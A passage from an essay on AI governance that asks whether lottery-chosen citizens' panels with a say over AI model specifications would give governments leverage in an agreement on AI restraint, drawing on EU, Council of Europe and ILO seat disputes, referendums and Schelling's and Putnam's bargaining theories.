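A compromise would give every population some seats by right and offer more to countries that accepted restraint. Doubling Brazil's share, for example, would add another 26 members. The extra seats would count as a reward, and no population would go entirely without a voice. But a government still could not use the extra seats in bargaining.

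### Who decides what the models do

Citizens' voice is worth even less to a government if it does not change how AI models behave. AI companies have asked the public for advice several times, but so far their own staff have always made the final decision.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, according to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. The organisers removed statements for reasons such as being hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible, in their view, which left 275. They then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. The resulting constitution shared roughly half its concepts and values with the one Anthropic's employees had written.

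Anthropic trained two small research models, one on each text. They did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public constitution was less biased on all nine social dimensions tested. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the experiment, cites a growing consensus that developers alone should not decide how models behave. But Anthropic had not promised to use the result in its products. It later used one clause to train a released model, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025).

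The organisers kept only the statements with enough support in both of the opinion groups the voting revealed. For instance, participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so neither view went into the constitution. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it leaves out the disputes in which a government would most want a vote.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a consultation with a more international group of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Roughly a third were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. They ranked possible answers to sensitive questions without reading the company's model specification, and researchers compared their rankings with those of an AI model applying the specification. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content,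 sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The researchers turned some of these disagreements into proposed amendments. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and set the rest aside as undesirable or impractical. It did not check the final wording with the participants. It also warned that the higher a rule ranked in the specification, the less likely it would be to accept a change. Governments would probably care most about the highest-ranking rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) credits public feedback with many changes since 2024, but staff across the company still give final approval.

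Anthropic produced its January 2026 constitution for Claude without a public process like the one in 2023. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models among its authors. For future versions, Anthropic expects to keep asking for feedback from experts in fields such as law, philosophy and theology. If Anthropic, its business customers and its users want different things from Claude on safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes "get the final say". *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) sums up this arrangement as "Anthropic decides" and contrasts it with the 2023 public experiment.

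Askell and colleagues accept that government regulation can influence the company's decisions. Governments can therefore affect the models in a way that a citizens' panel cannot. A country that had agreed not to build frontier AI could still regulate the models that companies sold there, although companies might not go to much trouble for a small market.

Advice can change a model even when nobody has to follow it. In 2026 Anthropic held discussions with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and said these might inform the constitution. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes an experiment that came out of one session, in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments while working on a task. Claude misbehaved much less often in several internal tests, though the researchers do not yet know whether the reminder itself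 helped or just the pause to call it up. The participants seem to have had some effect even though they had no power to require any of this.

Even control over the whole text would not mean control over the models. Joe Carlsmith, a lead author on Claude's constitution, explains in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (2026) that such a document matters mainly because developers use it to create and grade training data. He adds that Claude's constitution covers the main production models but not necessarily others, such as research models. The 2023 experiment shows how much can depend on training. Early versions of both research models apologised for their harmful behaviour when someone typed "hey", because the training had rewarded harmlessness too heavily. Staff fixed this by adjusting the training, without changing either constitution.

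A company could presumably weaken a principle in the same way without changing its wording. That would make a government's vote on the text less valuable too, which is a reason to doubt any compensation that consists only of a say over the specification. A government would also want to know who checks that the models follow the specification.

### Making a panel's decision binding

Ovadya and colleagues rank public processes by how much power an organisation hands over. At level one, participants inform a decision that the organisation still makes. At level two, they write a decision that takes effect unless the organisation vetoes it under rules it set in advance. At level three, their decisions are binding. At level four, binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions, and at level five, participants also help decide how and when such processes run.

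They put Anthropic's 2023 experiment at level one, but think the same process could have reached level three if the company had committed to adopting the result. Companies can make such commitments. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, although its members are not a representative sample and its advice on broader policy is not binding.

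A government would have less reason to rely on a company's promise than on a law, but no world government exists to pass such a law. Verhulst and Chwalisz (2025), in *The case for local and regional public engagement in governing artificial intelligence*, object to a global assembly on AI partly because no public authority exists at that level to enforce its decisions. An earlier global citizens' assembly on climate produced a declaration of seven one-sentence statements, and they find it hard to identify any concrete effect beyond the participants' experience. They would rather fund local and regional assemblies, which are closer to authorities that can act.

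A national government could enforce a panel's decisions by refusing to buy AI models that don't follow them. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms, that would select three model constitutions. AI companies could ignore all three, but then they couldn't sell their models to the federal government. In *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, Frazier (2026) points out that regulating a constitution's contents directly would be harder in the United States, because the First Amendment protects speech.

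Other countries could copy Frazier's council. If twenty restrained states bought AI models only from companies that followed their citizens' chosen constitution, those citizens might have real influence without anyone's permission. But that influence would come from the governments' money, which they could also use to bargain for something else and would have even if nobody offered their citizens a voice.

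A state that owns or funds a model can give its citizens a more direct role. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that citizens repeatedly draft, test and revise the constitution of a state-backed national model, which could give the model a democratic legitimacy that commercial models lack. A country under restraint could do this only with models below the frontier.

### The dilemma of control

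To gain leverage from its citizens' voice, a government could choose the participants itself or tell them how to vote. It could then promise their votes to Japan and expect to keep the promise. But the participants would in effect be the government's delegates, and the voice would no longer be the citizens' own.

A government could also have partial control over a citizens' panel, because whoever prepares the briefing could influence the result without giving anyone an instruction. Under Frazier's proposal, council members would spend three months learning about AI before starting work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would probably have a central role in preparing and vetting the material. It would also analyse the constitutions submitted to the council, and it could call members back to consider amendments if AI capabilities changed. Frazier intends the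 Center's role as neutral expert help, and a panel does need someone to explain the subject.

The more reliably a government can predict and steer its citizens' decisions, the more it can get in exchange for them, but others then have less reason to treat those decisions as the citizens' own. A small amount of control might be the worst choice, because it could discredit the panel without making its votes reliable enough to trade.

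An authoritarian government could pressure panel members more easily than a democratic one, which would risk a scandal. On a panel drawn in proportion to population, a very large authoritarian state might control more than 170 votes, while the votes of rival democracies would stay with their citizens. A democratic government might therefore consider a binding global panel worse than no panel unless it trusted the safeguards against pressure.

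### Five forms of voice

In *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, Davies sets out five options for involving citizens, including an independent global assembly, dialogues across many countries, and citizens' reviews of AI summits. A government interested in leverage would care less about the format than about who can stop a decision and whose orders they follow.

| Form of voice | Can the government trade it? | Can it threaten with it? | Can it withhold it? |
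|---|---|---|---|
| Government veto | Yes, by promising its consent | Yes, without any allies | Yes, by refusing consent |
| Government vote | Yes, if others want the vote | Yes, if losing the vote would hurt others | Yes, by abstaining |
| National panel with a veto | No, except perhaps its timing and agenda | No, but it can warn of a likely veto | Only if it can refuse to convene the panel |
| Global panel with binding power | No | No | Only by keeping its citizens out |
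| Global advisory panel | No | No | Only by keeping its citizens out, which matters less |

The national panel with a veto is the least clear case, because much depends on its rules. Suppose an amendment cannot take effect until a Brazilian panel has approved it, and the Brazilian government decides when the panel meets. The government could block any amendment it disliked by never convening the panel. It could also offer Japan an early meeting in return for better access to the Japanese market for Brazilian beef. It would have considerable leverage without telling any member how to vote.

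If the amendment passed automatically unless the panel objected in time, the government would lose most of this power, because failing to convene the panel would let the amendment pass. An independent secretariat that convened the panel on a fixed schedule would have a similar effect. A government offered a national panel as compensation should therefore examine the rules for convening the panel, which may be worth more to the government than the veto.

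### Value without leverage

The argument that a government gets little or no leverage from a global citizens' panel is fairly convincing, but it does not follow that the panel is worthless to the government. Governments use leverage to get things they want, and a panel may give them some of those things directly. For example, if both Brazilians and their government want AI models to work well in Portuguese, a panel that requires this gives the government something it would otherwise have had to bargain for.

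A government that doesn't control its country's vote is also less likely to be punished for it. The United States, for example, would have had much less reason to cut Yemen's aid if Yemeni citizens chosen by lottery had cast the country's vote in the Security Council.

A government may also simply care whether its citizens have a say. In the invented example, the panel would be enough if the government valued it at 2 rather than 0.5. A binding panel whose members mostly agreed with the government might be worth that much, provided that Brazilians could serve on it only if Brazil accepted restraint. An advisory panel that companies could ignore would probably be worth much less.

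## Seats that governments fought for although others filled them

Governments have sometimes fought hard over seats that other people fill. Voters elect the members of the European Parliament, national parliaments choose the members of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, and half of each country's delegates to the International Labour Organization represent its employers and workers. Disputes over such seats would be hard to explain if the seats were worthless to governments.

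### Germany, France and Belgium at Nice

The European Union makes most of its laws in two bodies. In the Council, ministers vote on behalf of their governments. In the European Parliament, elected members sit with political allies from other countries, and EU law forbids them to accept binding instructions. Governments therefore hold the voice in the Council, while citizens hold the voice in the Parliament, although politicians exercise it.

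EU leaders met at Nice in December 2000 to redistribute the votes in both bodies before new countries joined. Germany, with about 82 million people to France's roughly 60 million, wanted more Council votes than France. President Chirac, who was chairing the summit, refused. According to Agence Europe's *After three days of negotiations, the "Treaty of Nice" is born* (2000), he said that the two countries had reconciled "on a strictly equal footing". Each country got 29 votes, as did Britain and Italy.

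France was much more flexible about the Parliament. France and Germany each had 18 seats in its 1952 forerunner, according to a CVCE history, and their seat numbers stayed equal until after German reunification. By 1994 Germany had 99 seats and France 87 (CVCE, *Number and distribution of seats*). At Nice, Germany kept its 99 seats, while France accepted a cut to 72 in an EU of 27 countries.

France refused to let Germany have one more Council vote than France had, but it let Germany's lead in Parliament seats grow from 12 to 27. This is roughly what the objection predicts, since the French government casts France's votes in the Council but not in the Parliament. It is harder to say what the seats were worth to Germany, because Germany also gained from a new rule that let any government check whether a Council majority represented at least 62% of the EU's population. That rule favoured Germany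 as the most populous country, and Germany might have accepted equal votes in exchange for the rule alone.

Belgium's case looks more like a direct exchange. Belgium and the Netherlands had always had the same number of Council votes, but the final proposal gave the Netherlands 13 and Belgium 12. Belgium refused at first, then accepted after the other leaders offered, among other things, to raise its planned seats in the Parliament from 20 to 22, still fewer than the 25 it had at the time.

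According to Agence Europe, one justification for the extra seats was that Belgium is bilingual and each French-speaking party has a Dutch-speaking counterpart. This hints at a motive that has little to do with national influence. The politicians who negotiate treaties usually belong to parties that choose candidates for the Parliament, so more seats mean more posts for their colleagues, which a lottery would not provide.

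The two seats were probably not the only reason Belgium agreed. Its prime minister, Guy Verhofstadt, had wanted the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg together to have as much weight as one large country, and their 13, 12 and 4 votes did add up to a large country's 29. Chirac had also proposed holding a summit in Brussels, though Verhofstadt denied that this affected his decision.

### One more seat for Italy

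Seven years later, Italy threatened to block the Lisbon Treaty over a single seat. The treaty was to cut the European Parliament to 750 members. The Parliament's own *Proposal to amend the Treaty provisions* (2007) gave Germany 96 seats, France 74, Britain 73 and Italy 72. Italy had always had as many seats as France and Britain.

Romano Prodi, the Italian prime minister, first argued that the seats had "got nothing to do with the treaty itself" and could wait until after its ratification, according to EUobserver's *Italy seeks to delay MEP seats decision*. The Parliament adopted the proposal the next day, by 378 votes to 154. The journalist Simon Taylor reports that when EU leaders met in Lisbon a week later, Prodi threatened to veto the treaty unless Italy got as many seats as France and Britain.

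The leaders gave Italy 73 seats, the same number as Britain but still one fewer than France. They had already promised a limit of 750, so they described the new total as 750 members plus the Parliament's president. The president kept his vote, as Agence Europe's *Most MEPs satisfied with Lisbon Treaty* explains, so there were really 751 members.

One seat in 751 is 0.13% of the votes, and the Italian government would not control it, so influence is a poor explanation for Italy's fight. Italy's fallback weakens that explanation further. If the leaders had failed to agree, the Nice allocation would have applied (Oneindia, 2007). Italy would then have had 72 seats, the same number the Parliament was proposing, but France and Britain would also have had 72. Compared with Nice, Italy was losing only its equality with those two countries.

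Rank mattered partly because of politics at home. An American diplomatic cable, published in Scoop's *Eu Leaders Clinch Landmark Deal On "Lisbon Treaty* (2007), says Prodi was under pressure from the Italian opposition. Riccardi, in *Disagreements over allocation of seats at European Parliament*, blamed the Italian media and a handful of politicians for confusing the seats with the treaty, when the two had no legal connection. Prodi defended the result by counting citizens rather than residents. In Agenzia SIR's *Stronger and more effective*, he says Italy and Britain had the same number of citizens, while France had over two million more. Prodi's government fell about three months after the summit, long before any Italian could take the new seat.

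This is the best evidence against the objection, because a government bargained over a seat that it could neither fill nor instruct. But the other leaders gave up almost nothing by adding a 751st member, and Prodi never had to carry out his threat. Nobody knows whether he would have. Rank might persuade a government that was already close to joining an AI agreement, but it is hard to imagine Germany or South Korea giving up a frontier AI industry for it.

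### Russia's delegation in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg that is separate from the EU. Its Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) cannot make laws, but it elects the organisation's secretary general and the judges of the European Court of Human Rights. Under the organisation's statute, each national parliament chooses representatives from among its own members. Russia was entitled to 18 representatives, whose votes were formally their own.

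After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the Assembly suspended the Russian delegation's voting rights. It also barred the delegation from its leading committees and election-observation missions (RFE/RL, 2014). In 2016 Russia stopped sending a delegation.

The Russian government then turned to financial pressure. In June 2017 its foreign ministry suspended that year's payment to the Council of Europe until the delegation had all its rights back, according to TASS (2017). A speech published by PACE shows that Russia had already paid part of the year's contribution and withheld the rest. By the end of 2019 its debt would reach €90 million, according to Glas (2019), a legal scholar. Russia also threatened to leave the organisation if its delegation could not help elect the next secretary general in June 2019.

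Most of the other governments gave way. In May 2019, 39 of the 47 member states called for all members to take part equally, according to Gretskiy's *Russia and the Council of Europe*. In June the Assembly changed its rules so that a challenge to a delegation's credentials could no longer take away its members' right to vote or speak. It then readmitted the Russians by 116 votes to 62. PACE's *Challenge, on substantive grounds, of the still unratified credentials* (2019) called on Russia "in return" to pay its debts, release 24 captured Ukrainian sailors and cooperate with the inquiry into the downing of Flight MH17. Gretskiy saw no sign that Russia had conceded anything.

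The Russian government had therefore spent two years fighting for votes that its own ministers would not cast. It risked its place in the organisation and agreed to resume paying its annual fee. These are better measures of what the votes were worth to Russia than the €90 million it withheld, because withholding that sum saved it money.

Russia had several reasons to want the seats back. The Assembly elects the judges who hear cases against Russia, and by early 2019 it had elected more than half of them without any Russian votes, a complaint that appears in Meduza's *State Duma refuses to resume cooperation with PACE* (2019). Returning without conditions also undid one of the penalties for annexing Crimea, and that may have mattered more to Russia than the votes.

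The Russian foreign ministry spoke as if the seats belonged to Russian voters. In a July 2017 statement reported by TASS, it demanded a rule that only voters could take away an elected deputy's powers. But the government could predict what these deputies would do. Meduza reports that all four parties in Russia's lower house backed refusing to return until the Assembly restored the delegation's votes. The government controlled the seats in practice, though not formally, so the case does little to show that governments value a voice they cannot control.

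It does show that a government can use its leverage to obtain seats, even if the seats give it no leverage. Glas doubts the Assembly would have been so accommodating to a country that paid a smaller fee. A small country that wanted more places on a citizens' panel would have the same problem.

The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Its Parliamentary Assembly has since given limited seats to Russians whom Moscow does not control. In October 2025 it created a platform for dialogue with exiled opponents of the Russian government, and in January 2026 it named 15 participants, according to The Moscow Times' *Council of Europe Assembly Approves Candidates for Russian Anti-War Platform* (2026). The Kyiv Independent reports that they can attend committee meetings but not vote.

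Days after the platform was announced, Russia's security service opened criminal cases against the exiled businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky and 22 other members of an anti-war group (Russian Election Monitor's *Why is Russia’s PACE platform*). The Assembly's president called the charges "a direct response" to the platform (PACE's *Putin regime’s charges against Russian democratic forces*).

The comparison with a lottery is imperfect, because the platform admits only people committed to changing the Russian government, while a lottery would also pick that government's supporters. Still, the Kremlin plainly did not see 15 more Russians in Strasbourg as a benefit to Russia. An authoritarian government might consider places for its citizens on a panel worse than having none if it expected even a few of them to criticise it in front of foreigners.

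### Employers and workers at the International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets international labour standards, has combined government and non-government representation since 1919. Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference, and each delegate votes separately. The government formally nominates all four, but the ILO's constitution requires it to choose the employer and worker delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations.

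This arrangement assumes that employers and unions are independent of the state. In the Soviet Union, which rejoined the ILO in 1954, the state owned the enterprises and the Communist Party controlled the unions. The Soviet government could therefore count on four votes, but the American government could count on only two, because the American union leader and executive might vote against it or against each other. Western employers' delegates objected to sitting beside the managers of Soviet state enterprises and tried for years to keep them off the conference's committees.

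The United States had used the same tactic before Russia did. In 1970, after the ILO appointed a Soviet official as an assistant director-general, Congress withheld American contributions. In November 1975 Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, gave two years' notice of withdrawal. He complained in his letter that governments were coming to dominate the workers' and employers' groups. He also accused the ILO of applying human rights standards selectively, ignoring due process and taking up political disputes outside its remit. The United States left in November 1977, and the ILO lost a quarter of its budget.

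The captured seats were only part of the reason the United States left. The conference had also angered Congress and the American unions by giving the Palestine Liberation Organization observer status in June 1975. The United States came back in February 1980, when communist governments still controlled their countries' delegates. It would probably have stayed away longer if those delegates had been its main concern.

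The long American membership before 1977 counts a little against the objection. For over forty years the US government belonged to, and largely paid for, a body in which it controlled only two of its country's four votes. But nothing suggests that it would have joined for the other two alone. A mixed design might suit an AI agreement better than a pure citizens' panel. Each restrained state could have two government votes on the model specification and two votes for citizens chosen by lottery, and the government could at least trade its own two.

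The dispute also shows that a government may care less about controlling its own country's independent delegates than about whether a rival government controls theirs. The American worker delegate came from the AFL-CIO, the main union federation, which was among the strongest supporters of withdrawal. The US government accepted that delegate's independence but objected that the Soviet government controlled Soviet delegates.

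### What a lottery could offer a government

In these disputes, governments fought for seats they did not fill when the number of seats signalled their country's rank, as it did for Italy, or when they could predict or control the people who held them, as Russia could. A panel chosen by lottery could give governments rank and some ability to predict what its members would do, but no control over them if the panel worked properly.

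Rank would be the easiest to provide. If a formula based on population gave Brazil 26 places out of 1,000, its government would have nothing to negotiate and little to boast about. But the parties to an agreement could negotiate the number of places for each country and then fill them by lottery. Brazil's president could announce that Brazil had won as many places as a larger country, without knowing or caring who would sit in them. As with Italy's extra seat, the other parties would give up very little.

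Extra places could not raise every country's rank at once, however, because one country rises only if another falls. If twenty restrained states each got ten more places, they could gain only on countries outside the agreement. That possible gain makes the places more attractive than their effect on AI models alone would, at least while some comparable countries stay out. Rank is also worth more in a body people have heard of. Italian newspapers cared about the European Parliament, but they might not care about a panel that advises AI companies.

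The result of a lottery is partly predictable. Suppose 80% of Brazilians want AI models to refuse to help with mass surveillance, and their government agrees. If 26 Brazilians were chosen at random, on average about 21 would share that view, and the number would be between 17 and 25 about 95% of the time. The government would then have a reason to want more seats, since another 26 would probably add about 21 supporters and 5 opponents.

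Extra places on the panel help the government only while a large majority of its people agree with it and the panel's discussions do not change many minds. On a question that divided Brazilians evenly, extra places would be as likely to hurt the government's position as to help it. The prediction is also less reliable than Russia's was, because Russian deputies had careers to protect, while panel members would go home after a few months. Governments that often disagree with their public would have the least reason to want a larger panel delegation, although their citizens might want one most.

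A lottery is supposed to rule out government control, so a government could get it only by rigging the draw or pressuring the members, which leads back to the dilemma of control. The ILO dispute suggests that if a large authoritarian state appeared to be directing its members, democracies might refuse to fund the panel or leave it, as the United States left the ILO in 1977. To prevent this, the organisers would need to check each country's draw and protect its members from reprisals, and a government that wanted control would have good reason to refuse both.

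## When a decision outside a government's control strengthens that government

If Brazil's citizens make the final decision on an agreement, Brazil's government cannot concede on their behalf, however hard other governments push. This can be an advantage in a negotiation, and it is the best reason to think that citizen participation might give a government leverage even when the government doesn't control what citizens decide.

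Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator's strength can come from "the power to bind oneself". His example is a man who wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows this and holds out for nearly that much. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would rather not buy. If the seller prefers $16,000 to keeping the house, the buyer gets it at that price.

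The bet works only if the seller knows about it and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling noticed that the seller could offer the third person a small sum to cancel the bet, since the third person wins nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Betting with many people would make this harder, because the seller would have to deal with all of them. A panel chosen by lottery has a similar advantage over a parliament, because Japan can court Brazilian senators for years but cannot approach panel members before the draw.

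Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, recounts that the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether people can make firm commitments. Schelling applied the idea to diplomacy. If American law fixes the negotiators' position, and Congress will clearly not meet in time to change the law, other governments have little reason to press for more.

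### Negotiating at two tables

Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) built on this with the idea of a "two-level game", in which a head of government bargains both with foreign counterparts and with the people at home whose approval the deal needs. That approval may be formal, such as the two-thirds vote a treaty needs in the US Senate, or informal, as when trade unions decide whether to cooperate with an austerity programme.

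Putnam calls the range of agreements that would win approval at home a "win-set". Two governments can reach a deal only if their ranges overlap. A wide range makes a deal more likely but also makes it easier for the other side to press the negotiator for concessions, which a narrow range gives the negotiator an excuse to refuse. During the talks on the Panama Canal, the American secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

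Suppose the countries keeping frontier AI offer Brazil an annual payment for its restraint. They would pay up to $10 billion, and Brazil's government would accept $4 billion or more. Suppose also that the two sides always settle halfway between the lowest and highest payments that everyone would approve.

| Who must approve in Brazil | Lowest acceptable payment | Most the others would pay | Result |
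|---|---|---|---|
| Government only | $4 billion | $10 billion | $7 billion |
| Government and a panel that wants at least $8 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion | $9 billion |
| Government and a panel that wants at least $11 billion | $11 billion | $10 billion | No deal |

The first panel earns Brazil an extra $2 billion a year without taking instructions from the government. The second blocks a deal that both governments wanted. Talks would also deadlock if the Brazilian panel insisted on $8 billion and a legislature on the other side refused to pay more than $7 billion. Putnam notes that Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements before the Falklands War, but each was rejected in one capital or the other because of domestic politics.

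Governments rarely know exactly what voters or a panel will accept. In the example, a $9 billion payment is $5 billion above the government's minimum, while the payment it would get without a panel is only $3 billion above it. If the panel might reject even $9 billion, which would end the talks, the government does better with a panel only if the chance of approval is above 60%.

Doubt about whether a deal will be approved also makes other governments warier. After Congress refused to carry out part of an American trade deal from the 1960s, a 1974 law guaranteed that Congress would vote on each trade agreement as a whole, without amending it. Putnam explains this as an attempt to reassure trading partners by the American government, which had found that it could be too constrained.

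Putnam also points out that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot plead domestic opposition as convincingly as those from a democracy. Similarly, a government that steers its panel can promise the panel's votes, but nobody will believe it when it says that the panel would never agree. The independence that prevents a government from promising a panel's votes therefore also makes the panel useful for tying the government's hands.

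### Two referendums that won concessions

In June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty by 50.7% to 49.3%. The treaty created the European Union and set out a plan for a single currency, but it could not take effect without Denmark. In December the other eleven governments agreed that Denmark could stay out of the single currency, common defence, and EU-level law-making on justice and policing. They also confirmed that EU citizenship would not replace Danish citizenship. The following May, 56.7% of Danish voters approved the treaty on these terms.

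Ireland had a similar experience with the Lisbon Treaty, which 53.4% of its voters rejected in June 2008. The other governments promised that every country would keep a member on the European Commission, although the treaty had provided for a smaller Commission. They also gave legally binding guarantees that the treaty did not affect Irish taxes, military neutrality or abortion law. In October 2009, 67.1% voted yes.

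Putnam mentions that a negotiator can put a trial agreement to a vote to prove that people at home will not accept it. The Danish and Irish governments had not planned to lose their referendums, but the defeats had the same effect, because other governments no longer had to take their word for what voters would reject.

The concessions were smaller than they look. The Maastricht Treaty had already allowed Denmark to hold a referendum before joining the single currency. Most of the Irish guarantees only confirmed what the Lisbon Treaty meant. The financial crisis may have done as much as the guarantees to change Irish voters' minds. The promise about the Commission was a real change, but it benefited every other country too.

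It is also unclear whether the Danish government was better off. The 1992 referendum strengthened Denmark's position in favour of what voters wanted, but the government had negotiated the original treaty and campaigned for it, so the exemptions gave it less European integration than it had wanted. Voters later rejected government proposals to adopt the euro, in 2000, and to loosen the justice exemption, in 2015. They gave up the defence exemption only in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

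In the example about payments, Brazil's government and its panel both want more money, so the panel's stubbornness helps the government. But they might disagree about a model specification. If the panel insisted on AI models that refused to help the police with surveillance, and the government wanted that help, being unable to overrule the panel would win the government a concession it did not want.

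### A referendum that did not

Bertoncini (2017) is much more skeptical of referendums as bargaining tools. He describes the 2015 Greek and 2016 Hungarian referendums as weapons in a power struggle between equally legitimate governments, and calls such votes "hopeless". He argues that one country's voters cannot impose their will on all the others.

In July 2015, 61% of Greek voters rejected their creditors' terms for further loans. About a week later, the government accepted a new bailout with harsh conditions. Banks had closed, and the country risked being forced out of the euro, which most Greeks wanted to keep.

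Denmark and Ireland could block treaties that the other governments wanted. Greece needed money that the other governments could refuse to lend, and a vote at home did not improve its alternatives to a loan. A Brazilian panel could refuse to continue Brazil's restraint, but it could not make anyone pay for it. Its refusal would give Brazil leverage only if others wanted the restraint to continue.

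### Tests of the claim

Famous referendums are a poor sample, because people remember the ones that changed something. Researchers have therefore tested the claim on larger sets of EU negotiations.

*In View of Ratification* (Hug and König, 2002) studied the talks that led to the Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. Governments dropped half of the issues under discussion to make approval at home easier. Those that faced higher hurdles to approval were better at getting rid of issues they disliked.

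*Bringing Parliaments Back In* (König and Slapin, 2004) compares governments' positions in the same talks with the final treaty, and uses opinion polls to estimate what each national parliament would accept. Governments did best when their parliament was somewhat more sceptical of integration than they were, and badly when the two were far apart. Denmark's position was closest to the final treaty. Its government needed either five sixths of parliament or a referendum to approve the treaty, and negotiators remembered that Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty in 1992.

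However, a country's position being close to the result is weak evidence that the country caused it. A country that happens to hold moderate views will like many compromises it did not influence.

Hug and Schulz (2007), in *Referendums in the EU's constitution building process*, tested whether referendums strengthened governments in the final talks on the proposed EU constitution by measuring how far six issues moved towards each government's position. By the time the talks ended in June 2004, nine of the EU's 25 countries had announced a referendum on the constitution or were required to hold one. Countries with a referendum gained 1.11 points on average and the others 0.94. The difference is far too small to rule out chance, since its standard error is about five times as large.

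In theory, a referendum should help a government only when voters might say no, and the results roughly fit this. Among countries with referendums, those with more sceptical voters gained more, and those with supportive voters gained less than countries without a referendum. But the estimates are imprecise, and in the simplest comparison, sceptical voters did not help countries with referendums reliably more than they helped countries without them. An analysis of each issue separately gave the theory stronger support, but a different measure of gains in the final talks gave it none.

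The results are more discouraging for issues that governments considered vital, on which countries with referendums lost slightly more than the others did (0.22 points compared with 0.09). Sceptical voters seemed to help a government on these issues whether or not it had called a referendum. If so, a government may get much of the benefit from public opinion alone, without giving anyone a formal veto.

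Studies of ordinary EU law-making found that domestic constraints gave governments little or no advantage. In *Bargaining Power in the European Union*, Schneider, Finke and Bailer examined 162 disputed issues in 66 proposed laws. More than 150 experts helped them place each government's position and the outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. A standard bargaining model that ignored domestic constraints missed the outcome by an average of 21 points. Adding the constraints raised the average error to about 23.

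This test is weaker than it sounds. The researchers measured constraints by the powers of each parliament's committee on EU affairs and its political distance from the government. A committee in which the governing parties have a majority is much easier to manage than a referendum. Also, 111 of the 162 issues needed only a qualified majority of governments, so a government that refused to move could be outvoted. But the results were mixed even for the 51 issues that required unanimity. Adding the constraints improved the predictions very slightly for 39 of those issues and worsened them for the other 12.

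Bailer and Schneider (2006), in *Nash versus Schelling*, likewise find that models with domestic constraints predict EU laws little better than standard models. They describe a dispute over whether chocolate could contain vegetable fats other than cocoa butter. Belgium and France, under pressure from their chocolate industries and some cocoa-exporting countries, delayed the law for years but got only part of what they wanted.

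A decision outside a government's control therefore seems to strengthen that government in treaty talks, where each country can refuse to sign, but to matter little in routine law-making. An agreement on AI restraint would be more like a treaty. However, these studies all cover European governments that expected to keep working together, and none covers a panel chosen by lottery.

### A benefit that governments can give themselves

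Governments would probably tie their own hands more often if doing so were very valuable. Closa (2007) attributes ten governments' promises of referendums on the EU constitution mainly to domestic politics, including weak parliamentary majorities and quarrels within ruling parties. Hodson and Maher (2022), in *Single issue EU referendums*, studied eight other votes on particular EU questions in five countries. Leaders called them to manage their parties, beat electoral rivals or become more popular.

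A referendum called for these reasons can still strengthen a government's position abroad, because other governments face the same voters whatever the leader's motive. It may even convince them more than one that looks like a bargaining trick. But leaders evidently do not value the bargaining advantage enough to seek it often.

Another problem with treating a constraint on a government as compensation is that a government can usually constrain itself without anyone's permission. If other countries gave Brazil's government a veto over changes to the model specification, it could hand that veto to a citizens' panel whenever it liked. Giving the veto directly to a panel would deny the government that choice and give it nothing extra.

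Making the panel compulsory might help a government that expected to give in under pressure. A clause in the agreement requiring the panel would be a weak safeguard, because the governments applying the pressure would gladly waive it. Brazil's own constitution would be a better place for the rule. Brazil needs the other countries to grant the veto itself, by recognizing that nothing changes without Brazilian consent.

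### Protection from threats

Not controlling a decision helps a government that wants to demand more. A weak government may care more about not being bullied, and a lack of control can help with that too.

Schelling later made the point with the secret ballot. Nobody will pay for a vote without some way of checking how the voter cast it, so secrecy takes away the voter's power to sell. It also protects the voter from intimidation, since a threat is useless if nobody can tell whether the voter obeyed. The secrecy has to be compulsory, because someone who is free to show their ballot can be ordered to show it.

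A government that cannot trade away its country's vote is also harder to threaten over it. Germany might lose from this overall, because it could get a lot in return for its vote and resist most threats. But a state that depends on foreign aid or foreign AI models could benefit. Yemen, for example, lost American aid over its vote in the Security Council. A small state could be in an even worse position if the United States and China each threatened to cut it off unless it voted their way. It would lose something whatever it did, and might prefer not to have a vote.

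Schelling gives an example of the same tactic from the Korean War. Giving South Korean troops access to prisoner-of-war camps let them release prisoners on their own. The United States no longer controlled that decision, so others could not influence it by threatening the United States.

A national citizens' panel would give only partial protection against foreign threats. Even if its members voted in secret, the result would be public, so a foreign government could still threaten the country as a whole. It could warn that it would cut off Brazilian hospitals' access to its medical AI models if the panel rejected an amendment, and members might give in to protect the hospitals. They might instead vote no out of anger, which would make such threats riskier for the government making them.

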